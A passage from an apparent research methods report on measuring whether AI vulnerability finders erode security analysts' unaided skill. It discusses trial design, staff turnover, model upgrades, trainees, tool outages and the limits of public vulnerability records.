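After one session, both groups that used the tool score 13 points below the analysts who never had it. By the fourth, the analysts who lost the habit are only one point behind, while those who lost skill are still 11 points behind. Averaging the four sessions would make the lost habit look like a lasting loss of five points. The group that never had the tool is also necessary, because the sessions themselves provide practice.

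If an analyst's score recovers quickly, that suggests the analyst had disengaged rather than lost the skill, but people can also relearn a rusty skill quickly. Researchers should withhold the answers until after the last session, so that analysts have less to learn from. Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. Researchers could instead pay a bonus for each flaw found in a randomly chosen session. If the bonus immediately restores an analyst's score, low effort probably caused the decline.

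Showing analysts a single function and asking whether it contains a flaw would also help. If they recognise a flaw there that they missed when searching the whole program, they can still recognise it but have lost something in how they search. A deficit that persists despite a bonus and direct questions is good evidence of lost skill.

The distinction between a lapsed habit and a lost skill matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A few days of unaided work may be enough to restore a habit, while a lost skill calls for retraining. In both cases, however, if the tool fails without notice, analysts will perform only as well as they did in their first session without it.

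### Staff turnover and new models

A team's average score can change when people join or leave, even if nobody's skill changes. Suppose a team of 20 analysts finds 50% of the flaws on average, and the five best, who average 70%, leave. The remaining 15 average about 43%. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed AI users at a German university three times over six months. They had 21 participants the first time, 36 the second and 23 the third, as some people left and others joined. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that their results cannot show what caused any change.

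A trial should follow the same analysts throughout and try to give departing analysts a final test. Even with random assignment, departures can bias the results if different kinds of people leave each group. For example, if the most skilled analysts in the no-tool group quit because they have to work without AI, that group's average score will fall and the trial will underestimate any harm from the tool.

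The tool will also change during the year. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) lists eight upgrades within two families of Anthropic's models between February and September 2026. In a trial with random assignment, it is probably better to allow upgrades and record their dates than to keep one version throughout, because few people would still be using that version by the end. The result then describes a year with an up-to-date tool, and the unaided tests stay comparable because they don't involve the tool. Upgrades cause more trouble in a stepped-wedge trial, since early and late teams start with different versions.

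### Trainees

Trainees normally improve, so the employer should compare those who use the tool with trainees it randomly assigns to learn without it. Trainees who use the tool and go from finding 20% of flaws to 35% have improved, but less than they should have if the others reach 50%.

The trainees without the tool also need good teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to assess breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with CAD scored 52 afterwards, those taught in person by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. CAD therefore looks much better than studying alone but no better than a human teacher. With only about four people in each group, the true difference between CAD and the expert could easily be ten points.

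*Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 randomised trials from medicine. AI-assisted training worked better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but made no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis, which are closer to an analyst's work. The results may not apply to vulnerability finders, which just report flaws, because many of the systems in the trials were built to teach, for instance by giving feedback on a trainee's technique.

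A fair trial would give both groups the same mentoring, the same code and the same working hours. It should test everyone with and without the tool, because trainees who learn with it may become better at checking its reports. After a year, the other trainees could get the tool too, and further tests would show whether any gap in unaided skill closes. The trial may be easier to run on a training course than in a company, since teachers can control which tools students use for their exercises.

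### Tool outages

An outage takes the tool away from everyone at once, including people who would never volunteer to work without it. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua followed 297 developers who had used it in the three days before the cutoff. Of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that credited a Claude model, 82.3% credited Fable 5 in those three days. During the suspension, only 0.9% did, and 74.6% credited Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

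The developers switched to another model within a day, so the outage shows the effect of losing one model, not of losing AI altogether. Access to Fable 5 made no significant difference to the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week. The acceptance rate could hardly have revealed a loss of skill anyway, because projects had accepted about 93% of these developers' pull requests before the model's release. In a sample, the developers themselves had approved 95% of the changes.

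*Beyond Code* (2025) compares the activity of software developers in Italy, which banned ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023, with that of developers in France and Portugal. Its productivity measure counts new projects, code updates and pull requests. These counts don't measure how many flaws the developers would have overlooked.

Even during a complete outage of the AI tool, researchers could not show deskilling without the analysts' unaided scores from before they adopted it, or scores from a comparable group that never used it.

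An employer could keep unused test sets ready for outages. Testing analysts on the first day would measure their unaided performance before they had time to practise, and a 19-day outage would be long enough to repeat the test and see whether their performance recovered. The employer would have to block substitute tools during the tests. It could also switch off the AI vulnerability finder on randomly chosen days, which would be more reliable than waiting for a failure.

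### Records of who found each flaw

Public vulnerability records cover thousands of finders over many years and cost little to analyse. They might show that people who once reported many flaws now report fewer, but they are poor evidence of why.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that the official record includes a finder for fewer than half of vulnerabilities. Adding software vendors' acknowledgements and other sources raised the share to 73%. Only 14 of the 41,299 finders in the resulting database are AI systems. AI has certainly contributed to more discoveries than this count suggests, because a person who finds a flaw with AI can take credit under their own name.

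Many findings also reach the public record late or not at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published vulnerability records.

People and AI also tend to find flaws in different ways. In *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source software, 51.5% of the bugs AI discovered were found by reviewing source code, compared with 5.6% for reports without AI involvement. About two thirds of the reports without AI involvement came from people who ran into a problem while using the software. Comparing how many bugs people and AI found would therefore be a poor way to judge who is better at searching code.

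The biggest problem with recording who found each flaw first is that the record does not show who else could have found it. Suppose an analyst can find ten flaws a year in a program, and a new tool finds eight of them on its first day. The analyst's recorded finds will fall by 80%, from ten to two, even if their skill has not changed.

For each confirmed flaw, an employer could record who found it first, whether they had already seen the tool's report, and which analysts had previously examined the same code. When a flaw comes to light later, the employer could check who had missed it and whether they had been working with the tool. A rising share of misses among analysts who had searched without the tool would be a reason to test their unaided skills, but would not prove deskilling, because the flaws that come to light later may be getting harder to find.
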